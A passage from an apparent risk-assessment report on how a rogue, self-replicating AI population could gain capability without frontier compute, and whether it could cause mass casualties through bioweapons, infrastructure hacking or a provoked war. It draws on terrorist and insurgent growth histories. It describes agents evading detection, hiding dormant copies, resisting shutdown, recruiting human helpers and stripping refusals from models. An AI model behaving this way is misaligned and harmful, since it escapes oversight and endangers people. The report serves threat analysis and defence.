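A population could pose as an ordinary customer and pay to use a closed model. It would need money and an account that passed the provider's checks. It could then use the best publicly available model, which would remove the six-month lag for any work it sent there. It would not have access to the models that companies keep for their own use.

Hostile customers have used closed models for serious work before. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the operations in a hacking campaign, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. People ran that campaign and could supply any identity or judgment the model lacked. Anthropic also found out about it, so the case is mixed evidence on how well a provider's monitoring works.

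Price is a smaller obstacle than detection. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models solved every time. A population that used GLM-5.2 for nine tasks in ten and Opus 4.6 for the tenth would pay about $7.03 per task, or 15% more than for GLM-5.2 alone. The tasks worth sending to a better model would be harder than these and cost more, but the population would buy help only for tasks where its own model failed.

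But a population that buys access to another model would be back to using its own the same day the provider closed the account, so purchased access best suits a population that needs only occasional help with a difficult step.

### Better tools and division of labor

A model can achieve more without changes to its weights if it has better software around it, more time to work, or other agents to share the job. Examples include the single-processor worm that Guan and colleagues built and the work assignments on the Hugging Face attackers' message board. This requires only computing time and some skill at organizing work.

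Letting an existing model use more computing on a task can improve its abilities as much as replacing it with a new model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers reran the hacking tasks it had failed and let it process up to ten million tokens (pieces of words). That 3.4-fold increase is slightly more than enough to make up for a six-month lag at METR's rate. Hacking horizons were doubling more slowly, every 5.7 months, so the increase equaled about ten months of progress in hacking. Part of it may be luck, because each failed task got a second attempt. A population would also have to pay for the extra computing out of the same income that pays for new copies.

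Extra effort stops helping when the model meets something it can't do. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not determine whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to follow a long plan. If the problem was skill, more copies of the model would probably have got stuck at the same step. If it was planning, one agent could keep track of the plan while others carried out short pieces of it.

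Defenders can also use better tools and larger compute allowances, and they can usually get more of both. The main benefit to a rogue population is that a poor choice of model matters less. It could make up for a six-month lag by using more compute on each important task, though not on every task at once.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of a particular kind of work. In distillation, the examples are a stronger model's outputs. For either, a population would need an open-weight model, a set of good examples and enough chips to adjust the weights, which takes more memory than running the model.

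Improving a model can be very cheap. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions written by a stronger Google model. They also had it reason longer before answering. It solved 17 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 8 for the ordinary version. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $20 at November's rental price.

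The examples seem to have taught the model to use mathematics it already knew by working through problems at length. There were probably too few of them to teach it much new mathematics. A rogue population might make similar gains in narrow skills where it can collect good examples and check the results. It could draw some of those examples from its own record of successes and failures. But recent open-weight models already come with much of this training, so the easy improvements of early 2025 may no longer be available.

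Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from. If that model is closed, the population faces the same account checks as any other false customer while having to make many more requests. If it is a larger open-weight model, distillation may produce a better small model that runs on more of the machines the population can reach. That would bring a population on home computers closer to the six-month lag, but would not make it more capable than the best open-weight models.

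### AI research on a small budget

Agents might also look for better training methods themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open research problem, how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, over 800 combined hours and with $18,000 of computing. Two agents in the first case of the growth calculation spend about that much money in a year.

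The agents designed all of the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. That limitation matters more for a rogue population than for Anthropic, because nobody would be there to pick a problem worth solving. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, though this would matter less to a rogue population that runs small models.

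Agents can also make training cheaper by making the code faster. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups are relative to the code Anthropic supplied, so they don't mean that agents can train any model at a fiftieth of the usual cost.

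Both results come from closed models working inside a company. An open-weight model might match Mythos Preview's research skill some months later, but it would still have few chips for experiments. People disagree about whether that matters. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing, which counts against the strongest claims that computing is a bottleneck. He still thinks a shortage could slow progress later, and that some improvements may appear only in very large training runs.

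Anthropic spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, so its experience cannot rule out a bottleneck for a population with a few thousand chips. The population's agents could find useful tricks for small models. But to outpace AI companies, they would have to make far better use of each experiment, even though the companies employ more AI researchers of similar or better ability.

### Training over many scattered computers

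A population could try to train a new model on machines in different places. The chips in a training run usually exchange results constantly, over connections much faster than the internet. In distributed training, each site instead works alone for a while, then sends the others a compressed record of how its weights have changed. The population would need reliable machines at many sites, a large supply of training data and enough coordination to keep a run going for weeks.

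Companies and volunteers have shown that models can be trained on computers far apart from each other. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect organized the training of INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 eight-chip machines at a time, spread over three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that participants contributed over the internet.

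Training a model takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, according to a standard approximation. The table compares results from this approximation with Epoch AI's estimates for three models trained in data centers. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Where training took place | Calculations | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Scattered sites | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
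| Covenant-72B (2026) | Scattered sites | 5 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Data centers | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Data centers | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 13% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Data centers | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, so distributed training is growing quickly. It still took only around a thousandth as much as Grok 4, a frontier model from the year before, and the newest frontier models have probably used more than Grok 4 did.

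If a rented H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training, repeating the Kimi K2.5 run would take about four million chip-hours and cost $12 million at November's price. A thousand chips would need five and a half months, if slow connections didn't delay them. A population with the $300 million income considered earlier could afford this, but Moonshot already gave the model away in January 2026. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1 billion and take a thousand chips 40 years.

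Training a model from scratch is a poor use of a rogue population's money while companies keep publishing good weights. It would make more sense if the releases stopped, or if the agents wanted a model whose aims they had chosen. If the releases stopped, a population could slowly improve on the last free model, but it would fall further behind the frontier.

### Stolen frontier weights

Stolen frontier weights would remove the lag in one step, and the weights of an unreleased model could put a rogue population ahead of every public model. Somebody would first have to get past a leading company's security, and the population would then need machines that could run the model. No public evidence shows that a rogue population has obtained such weights.

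The population wouldn't have to steal the weights itself. A state, a criminal group or a dishonest employee might take them and sell or leak them, as in Ånestrand's story, and a population could then download them like anyone else. But defenders and criminals would then have the model too.

A stolen model also wouldn't receive the developer's later improvements. If open-weight models stay six months behind the best public models, they will match a stolen public model about six months after its release, and the population will lose its advantage over what it could have downloaded for free. With a stolen internal model, the advantage would last longer by however many months that model was ahead of the company's public releases.

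Six months could still matter. A population with a frontier model might use the time to gather money, machines and false identities that it would keep after the model had become ordinary. Theft would be far more dangerous if the stolen model could do something harmful that no open-weight model could, because six months might be enough time to do it.

### More capable without catching up

Suppose a population improves only by the cheapest method, downloading each new open-weight model. If open-weight models stay six months behind the best public models, the population's time horizon rises from 8.5 to 86 hours in a year. After six months it passes the 27 hours that the best public models reach today. Throughout the year, the best public models' horizon stays 3.2 times as long as the population's.

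The nuisance view and the growth view disagree about whether the harm a population can do depends on its ability compared with defenders or on its ability alone. Supporters of the nuisance view can correctly say that the population has gained nothing on its opponents, because the factor of 3.2 is constant, while supporters of the growth view can correctly say that the tenfold increase lets it do things it could not do a year ago.

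In some contests, a rogue agent's ability relative to its opponent's clearly matters. If a bank checks new customers with a frontier model, a rogue agent has to deceive that model, and it gains no advantage by improving only as fast as the model does. In hacking, defenders also get new abilities first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing such flaws. Many of them might be fixed before a rogue population could find them.

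The weak part of this reply is that a flaw, once found, must still be removed from every computer. Anthropic says the bottleneck in defense has already moved from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough. In October 2026 so many critical flaws became public that people began calling it "Black October", and emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this looks like "the system working", because more people and money are going into repairs. He also expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

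A published fix can help attackers for a while, as the Firefox test showed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a danger that begins before the update reaches users, so even careful owners are exposed for a time, and those who don't install the update remain exposed.

The same disagreement followed the Hugging Face attack. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic replied that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is convincing for large technology companies, which can distribute a new defense to all their machines. The critic is right about organizations that take years to install fixes, because a lead of four to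 seven months is too short for them to use.

Better frontier models do little to protect an organization that doesn't update its systems. A water company's control system that nobody has updated since 2024 will be no harder to break into in 2027, while the models that a rogue population can download will be much better. The argument that defenders will have stronger AI is even weaker for harms that don't require getting past a defender's AI.

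## Whether they could kill large numbers of people without frontier computing

Spreading a disease or starting a war with a false accusation would not require getting past a defender's AI. But to kill large numbers of people, an attacker needs more than intelligence: it also needs a motive, materials, a way to do the physical work, and time to finish before anyone intervenes. A shortage of frontier compute does not directly affect any of these. It protects people only by limiting the number and skill of a rogue population's agents.

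A biological weapon requires all four. An attack on power or water systems can take place entirely over the internet, so it needs hardly any materials or physical work, but the attacker must stay hidden in many systems at once. A population that provoked two states into fighting would rely on those states' weapons and soldiers. Some methods might kill thousands of people, which counts as a disaster on the scale used here, but would still be very unlikely to kill millions.

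### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, shows how far a group can get with money, scientists and intent but without practical skill. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and he set out to cause one after a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 election.

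That year the cult brewed an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin, a deadly poison. Members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. The liquid was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax. Some birds and pets died, but no people did. Neighbors complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until two years later.

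The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On March 20, 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Although the cult hoped to bring on the end of the world, it had killed far fewer people than a disaster would.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, drawing on interviews with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, concludes that the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, the cult would probably have failed to grow it, spread it or keep its own members safe. Richard Danzig, who led the study, told reporters that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab"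 (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

A rogue AI population would share most of these obstacles.

| Aum's obstacle | Would an AI population share it? |
|---|---|
| Getting dangerous material without leaving a trail | Yes |
| Lack of laboratory practice | Yes, and it would have no hands of its own |
| Crude equipment for producing and spreading the material | Yes, though it might plan better |
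| Haste, and failure to check whether anything worked | Less, if its models were careful |
| Danger to the attackers | Only to its human helpers |
| Keeping helpers loyal and silent | Yes, and it would start with no followers |

None of these obstacles is a shortage of computing power. A large population might not be short of money either. The population in the growth calculation would spend far more on computing each year than Aum spent on weapons, although no one has shown that agents could earn that much.

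Finding helpers may be the hardest part. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the cult's attacks. Because of their earlier crimes, they could not leave the group without risking prosecution. A rogue population could pay or deceive people, but each additional helper might become suspicious. If each of 20 helpers independently had a 5% chance of going to the police, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did.

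Bleek warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single, very strange case, and thinks a later group might be less inept. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how senior public figures predicted after the subway attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared followed. Either these weapons are very hard to make, or very few people who could make them want to. AI could make the weapons easier to produce without making anyone want to use them.

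### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, 153 people who had done little or no laboratory work attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using one that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

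Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

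So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models also often made mistakes about which materials to use, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is weak evidence of what autonomous agents could do in 2027. Even with a capability lag of six months, a rogue population could now run a model about a year newer than those in the trial. The trial also measured how well beginners use AI, and many of them made limited use of it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. An autonomous agent would direct the work itself instead of depending on a beginner to ask the right question, and it might look for trained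 helpers.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and divided the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. A rogue population would have to obtain the laboratory and materials in secret and make the whole process work from start to finish. For both sets of reasons, the trial is better evidence about beginners in 2025 than about the danger from rogue agents, and the researchers caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

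Anthropic judges that its newer models can give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of its two thresholds, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2.

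In November it reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model, they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

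The lower threshold matters more for a rogue population than for Anthropic's customers, whom Anthropic can monitor and block. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Nobody can block a model that runs on someone else's computer. If open-weight models trail by six months in biology too, a rogue population could have an open-weight model as capable as Mythos 5.1 by about March 2027.

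CB-1 still describes help for a person, so the AI population would need someone trained and willing. For now, that need and the difficulty of getting materials probably protect people more than the models' limits do. This protection has to be very reliable because a contagious disease spreads by itself, so one success could kill millions, whatever the size of the AI population behind it.

### Power, water and hospitals

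An attack over the internet avoids most of what stopped Aum, because agents can break into computers without a laboratory, dangerous materials or human helpers. They are also getting much better at it. In April 2026, the best model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended test network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. By December the institute had Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help.

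GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. At that price, a population with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000 attempts.

The conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of safeguards is realistic for a rogue population running an open-weight model. The lack of defenders is less realistic, because an alert team might have noticed the intrusion within 15 hours. But many real organizations would not have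 noticed it that quickly, if ten days is a typical time to detect an intruder.

Breaking into a company network also doesn't show that a model could attack a power station. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a more relevant test, in which a version of Claude Mythos Preview defeated a simulation of the kind of industrial control system that runs physical machinery in 3 of 10 tries. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard" but none rated "Elite". All these models are closed, but if open-weight models continue to trail closed ones in hacking by the measured lag, a rogue population might have an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027.

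Breaking into computer systems does not kill anyone by itself. Hospitals have generators, water companies store water, and engineers can restart many systems by hand. An outage would kill large numbers of people only if it outlasted these backups across an area too big for outside help to reach. An attack that disabled many hospitals and kept the power off could conceivably kill thousands. To kill millions, it would probably have to keep essential services down across a large country for weeks or months, despite the efforts of everyone able to repair them.

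In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that self-replicating agents could be persistent enough to cause a catastrophe. They expect states to build autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks. Such agents would probably target electricity, fuel and water, because the ability to cut these off is a powerful threat. A small state might also want an agent that would retaliate even if its government were destroyed. Competition would push states to deploy these weapons before fully testing them.

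If a state lost control of such an agent, scattered copies could lie dormant and reinfect machines that defenders had cleaned. Unlike an autonomous tank, software does not run out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar wrote that AI tools could already handle every stage of a cyberattack except the last, which is deciding what to do with the access and doing it. They expected the remaining work to be mostly joining the tools together. The Zero Energy result makes that expectation look reasonable, since each model carried out the whole break-in by itself.

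Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous agents could operate without supervision and move large models between computers without being exposed. They note that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt, and that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without prompt detection. These examples are good reasons to expect rogue agents to persist and do expensive damage, but they are weaker evidence that the agents could kill large numbers of people, because neither worm caused deaths on that scale.

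They also use "catastrophic" more broadly than this report does. Their scale starts at about the level of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people and would count here only as a disaster. A cyberattack might cause a catastrophe more easily by disabling a state than by killing millions of people, since a government could lose the ability to function long before that many of its citizens died.

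Many of the defenses that Dubber and Lazar recommend do not require better AI than the attacker has. They want utilities to keep paper records, to keep manual controls that even a very capable model cannot hack, and to separate their networks so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest. This is old advice, but many operators have not followed it because of the cost.

### Provoking a war

States already have the materials and people needed to kill millions. A rogue AI population that provoked a war between states would not need its own, and would only have to hide its identity until one government retaliated against another. Participants in the RAND exercises mistakenly suspected China, and a mistake like that could start such a war.

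But the population would have very little control over what happened next. The victim would have to blame another state, respond with force and keep fighting after the other side denied responsibility. If each of these had a one in five chance, the chance of all three would be less than 1%. The odds would be higher during a crisis, when leaders already expected an attack, and lower if governments had seen rogue agents try this before and had learned to suspect them.

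Human judgment provides some protection at each step. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. The weapons Dubber and Lazar describe would remove some of that protection, since an agent built to retaliate automatically might answer a forged attack before any official looked at the evidence. Of the three methods, provoking a war depends least on a rogue population's own abilities and most on decisions governments have already made.

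### Whether a population would want to kill

Unlike most people, Asahara wanted an apocalypse. Whether a rogue AI population would want one is a separate question from whether it could cause one.

Defenders tend to find conspicuous copies first, and the rogue agents that survive have other good reasons to stay quiet. Killing thousands of people would give governments a reason to hunt them by almost any means, including shutting down data centers. Killing millions might also destroy what the agents need to run, because people operate the power stations, repair the networks and make the chips. Until machines could do all this work, an AI population that killed most of humanity would soon stop running too.

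This argument makes mass murder an unlikely goal for the average agent, but natural selection removes behavior only after it has led to discovery. It would not remove an agent that quietly prepared an attack and looked peaceful until it acted. A large population could also include rare exceptions. If one agent in 10,000 wanted mass death, a population of 67,000 would include six or seven such agents. They might get little help, since the others would suffer from the response to an attack and would have a reason to stop them.

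A rogue AI population that expected governments to destroy it might prepare an attack on power grids as a deterrent, much as states keep nuclear weapons. The threat would only work if the population revealed that it existed, so a population that defenders had already found would be more likely to try this. People could then die because of a failed negotiation or a mistake.

Agents can also do serious harm without intending to. Those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. A population that extorted money from hospitals to fund itself might likewise kill patients as a side effect. Harm of this kind could plausibly cause many separate deaths, but it is unlikely to kill millions, because biological weapons and long national blackouts take deliberate preparation.

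If rogue AIs deliberately tried to kill people, they would most likely have got that goal from a person. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, needed years to build a group of followers who would murder for him, and some members of the cult tried to leave. Someone with his aims could now download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and give its copies the goal of killing people. If that person died or went to prison and the copies kept pursuing the goal, they would become a rogue population whose motive to kill did not come from selection for survival.

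## What insurgencies and criminal organizations show about growth from small beginnings

A rogue AI population would probably start small and in hiding. Many human groups have started that way, and a few went on to defeat governments. The Taliban and the Islamic State were both nearly destroyed and later ruled millions of people. But they are famous because they grew, and most groups that started like them did not grow.

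### How often small groups grow

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, studied 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006, recording each group's size, goals and, if it had ended, the main reason. By 2006, 244 were still active, and 136 had broken up while their members carried on in other groups. In the remaining 268 cases, the terrorism ended with the group. Of these groups, 114 (43%) ended because members turned to nonviolent politics, sometimes after a peace deal, 107 (40%) because of police and intelligence work, 27 (10%) because the group won, and 20 (7%) because of military force.

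Only 4% of the 648 groups had won, and terrorism usually contributed little even to these victories. Several Armenian groups, for example, disbanded because the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent. No group that wanted an empire or a social revolution succeeded.

Nearly two thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members. Those with more than 10,000 won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Police work was quite effective against groups below 1,000 members and almost never ended larger ones. This supports acting early against a growing group, but it doesn't prove that a group can't be stopped once it reaches 1,000 members. Groups that last longer have more time to recruit, and only two of the 30 largest operated in rich countries.

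The list probably also leaves out many groups that failed quickly. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, compared eight datasets and found that 25% to 74% of groups, depending on the dataset, did not survive past their first year, with an average of 52%. The datasets with fewer groups, including Jones and Libicki's, tended to show groups lasting longer, probably because they missed small, short-lived ones. Very roughly half of the groups that survived their first year ended before their tenth. Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2020), in *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016*, cover 760 groups and use a different record of attacks, so their newer data could refine these figures.

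The political scientist Janet Lewis, in *How Insurgency Begins*, tried to find every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, including the early failures. Of the 16 she counted, four became a real threat to the government, though none overthrew it. The other 12 could not hold a base in the country for more than a month or two. A widely used dataset, which includes only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, lists seven of the 16. According to a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Lewis also collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa, and the same dataset contains 32% of them.

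*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) examined 89 insurgencies at a much later stage, when they had already become established conflicts. Governments won 28 and lost 26, another 19 had mixed results, and 16 were unfinished or had no clear outcome. Insurgents won 36% of the conflicts that had a definite ending, while 4% of the terrorist groups won. Using established insurgencies to forecast what a new rogue AI population would do assumes much of the growth that is in dispute.

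The median insurgency lasted ten years, and the government's chances of winning rose slightly with time. This weak relationship counts against the idea that a group gets stronger simply by surviving. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers had fought for about two decades when the government let them run a semiautonomous zone in 2002, but by 2009 the army had destroyed their forces.

### The Islamic State, 2010 to 2014

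In the spring of 2010 the Islamic State's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, looked almost finished. Its two leaders died in April, and within about 90 days American and Iraqi forces had killed or captured 34 of its top 42 figures. Money and foreign volunteers were becoming scarce, according to the Washington Institute, and some cells were turning into local gangs that kidnapped and extorted to pay their own salaries. General Ray Odierno, the American commander in Iraq, said the group had also lost contact with al-Qaeda's senior leaders (FDD's Long War Journal, 2010).

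In May 2010, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi took over the group that later became ISIL. *ISIL's Political-Military Power in Iraq* (Knights, 2014) traces the four years of rebuilding that followed. American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, and the civil war in neighboring Syria gave the group secure bases and a new supply of suicide bombers. Car bombings in Iraq rose from an average of 10 a month in 2010 to 71 a month in 2013, doubling about every 13 months. Suicide attacks rose from six a month to 43. From July 2013, the group also concentrated on assassinating soldiers and police officers, on and off duty.

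By June 2014 ISIS controlled the streets at night in Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. It attacked on June 6, and government forces there collapsed within days. One estimate put the attacking column at 500 to 800 people in 150 vehicles. By August the group may have had 10,000 to 15,000 fighters in Iraq. Knights attributes its military power mostly to its enemies being weak and unprepared.

Foreign donors contributed little to this growth. According to the group's own documents, outside donations made up no more than 5% of its budget between 2005 and 2010. *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), a report by ICSR, a London research center on radicalization, estimates that the group took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014. The main sources were taxes and fees, oil, and looting, confiscations and fines, all of which depended on territory. For a while, each captured town helped pay for the next attack. Losing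 territory later reduced the group's income. By November 2016 it had lost 62% of its peak territory in Iraq and 30% in Syria, according to figures that ICSR cites, and its income that year was at most $870 million.

### The Taliban, 2001 to 2021

American forces and their Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban in late 2001, and it took two decades to return to power. Its leaders regrouped in Pakistan, and by 2006 it was fighting large battles in southern Afghanistan. United Nations monitors estimated its income at about $400 million in the year to March 2012, and at between $300 million and $1.6 billion a year by 2021. Much of this came from opium and taxes on trade and farming in areas it controlled.

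In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan. In August 2021 the Taliban captured most provincial capitals in about ten days and entered Kabul on August 15. The government had around 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, several times the number of Taliban fighters, but many units surrendered or went home.

A 2010 news story, reposted on the blog Feral Jundi, applied Connable and Libicki's findings to the war in Afghanistan. It listed three advantages for the Taliban: a refuge in another country, more selective attacks, and an opponent that was weak and dependent on direct outside support. The Taliban kept its refuge, and the Afghan government fell as its foreign support ended. Connable had warned that the study could not predict outcomes, and one match does not show that it can.

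In Cuba in 1958, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against an army of 30,000 to 40,000, but the army fell apart after its offensive failed and it lost American support. As in Mosul and Kabul, a small force won because a much larger army stopped fighting.

### Medellín and Port-au-Prince

The Medellín cartel used money from customers abroad to challenge the Colombian state. In the 1980s it supplied most of the cocaine that reached the United States, and in 1987 *Forbes* included the cartel's leader, Pablo Escobar, in its first list of the world's billionaires. The cartel wanted above all to stop Colombia from extraditing traffickers to the United States. Its gunmen killed the justice minister in 1984 and a leading presidential candidate in 1989. That November it blew up an airliner with 107 people on board.

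In June 1991 the assembly writing Colombia's new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians. Escobar surrendered the same day and moved into a prison built to his wishes. He escaped a year later, and in December 1993 Colombian police, with American help, found and killed him. The cartel forced Colombia to change one policy, but it could not survive a determined hunt by the Colombian state, the United States and criminal rivals.

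The gangs of Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, did more damage to a much weaker state. For years politicians and business owners paid them to deliver votes or protect property. The gangs became more independent as they earned more from ransoms, extortion and tolls on the main roads. Gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021, and by January 2023 the country had no elected national officials left.

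In February 2024 Haitian gangs that had fought each other joined forces and attacked the airport, police stations and prisons. The prime minister, who was abroad and could not fly home, announced in March that he would resign. By mid-2025 United Nations officials said gangs controlled about 90% of the capital, and violence had driven some 1.3 million people from their homes. That September the Security Council authorized a foreign force of about 5,500 to fight the gangs, initially for 12 months. The gangs relied mainly on rifles and roadblocks, yet they left the government unable to control its own capital, which comes close to the "state disabled" condition in this report's definition of a catastrophe.

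### A group that stayed small

November 17, a far-left group in Greece, lasted 27 years without growing. Between 1975 and 2002 it killed 23 people, starting with the CIA's station chief in Athens, and robbed banks. Police did not arrest any of its members until June 2002, when a bomb exploded in the hands of a man planting it. A court convicted 15 people the next year.

The group drew its members from relatives and trusted friends, which made the group very hard for the police to infiltrate but left it few people to recruit. Every new member, supplier or customer is another person who might talk, so a group often has to choose between secrecy and growth.

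Groups can also do enormous harm without taking power. The Lord's Resistance Army began in 1988 as one of the small Ugandan groups that Lewis studied. It never overthrew the government, but its war with the state lasted in Uganda until the mid-2000s and displaced an estimated 1.8 million people.

### The conditions of growth

Five conditions recur in these cases, though no group had all of them to the same degree.

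| Group | Refuge | Main income | State it faced | Outside sponsor | Public tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Syria during its civil war | Taxes, oil and looting | Unprepared | None of importance | Some, and much fear |
| Taliban | Pakistan | Opium and taxes | Weak and dependent on foreign aid | Parts of Pakistan's security services | Considerable in some rural areas |
| Medellín cartel | Friendly districts and bribed officials | Cocaine exports | Also fighting guerrillas | None | Some among the city's poor |
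| Port-au-Prince gangs | Districts the police could not enter | Ransoms, tolls and extortion | Close to collapse | Local politicians and business owners | Little, but much fear |
| November 17 | Ordinary homes in Athens | Bank robberies | Functioning | None known | Some in its early years |

A rogue AI population could hide more easily than any of these groups, but dormant copies do no work. The Islamic State used its bases in Syria to train fighters and prepare attacks. The equivalent for AI agents would be hardware on which they could run undisturbed. Connable and Libicki found that foreign refuges improved insurgents' chances only when the host provided them voluntarily. A country that refused to act against agents in its data centers could shelter them as Pakistan sheltered the Taliban.

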